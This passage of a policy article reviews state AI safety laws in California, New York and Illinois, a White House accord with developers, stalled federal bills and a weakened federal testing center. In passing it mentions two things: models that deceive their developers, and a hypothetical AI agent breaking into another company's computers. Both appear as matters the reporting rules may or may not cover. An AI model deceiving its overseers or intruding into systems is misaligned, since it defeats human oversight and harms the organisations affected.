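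The state laws are still fairly modest, mostly requiring companies to explain what they are doing and report when something goes badly wrong. Neither California nor New York requires developers to give officials a model before release, so their laws do not replace the federal testing center. California's reporting rules also might not cover an agent that broke into another company's computers but hurt nobody, because the state's definition of a critical safety incident is largely limited to deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and models that deceive their developers in especially dangerous ways.

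Even so, the laws give outsiders a way to check on developers that the federal arrangements do not. A Californian can read a developer's safety framework and compare it with what the company later did. If the company lied, the attorney general can sue. Under the White House accord, the same person would have to rely on the company's own account or a leak.

The laws could also make the federal promises easier to keep. A company that has to prepare an audit for Illinois can use much of the same work for the accord.

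### Federal bills

Congress could override the three state laws but had not done so by early December 2026. The Senate rejected a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025, and that December Trump told officials to draft a bill to preempt such laws. Developers still have to prepare for the New York and Illinois deadlines as if the laws will remain in place.

The accord could help either side of this debate. Supporters of preemption can argue that the leading companies have now accepted a national standard, so state rules are unnecessary. Opponents can reply that Congress would be replacing state laws that carry fines with a page of promises that has no such penalties. A federal law requiring the four layers would address much of this objection, and the companies have already agreed that such a law might eventually make sense.

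Congress has not given the testing center a secure legal basis either. Committees in both chambers approved bills to establish it in 2024, when it was still the AI Safety Institute, but neither bill became law. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a more demanding bill, which would require developers of the most advanced models to take part in a Department of Energy testing program before release or face fines of at least $1 million a day. That bill has not become law.

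No statute governs the center, so the administration can rename it, change its tasks or stop its reports at any time. Lawmakers can withhold funding, but the center has so little that this would mostly hurt the work they want it to do. Khanna asked Lutnick to explain by September 1 why the center had lost two directors and stopped publishing its assessments. In November the center still had no permanent director and had not resumed its reports on new American models.
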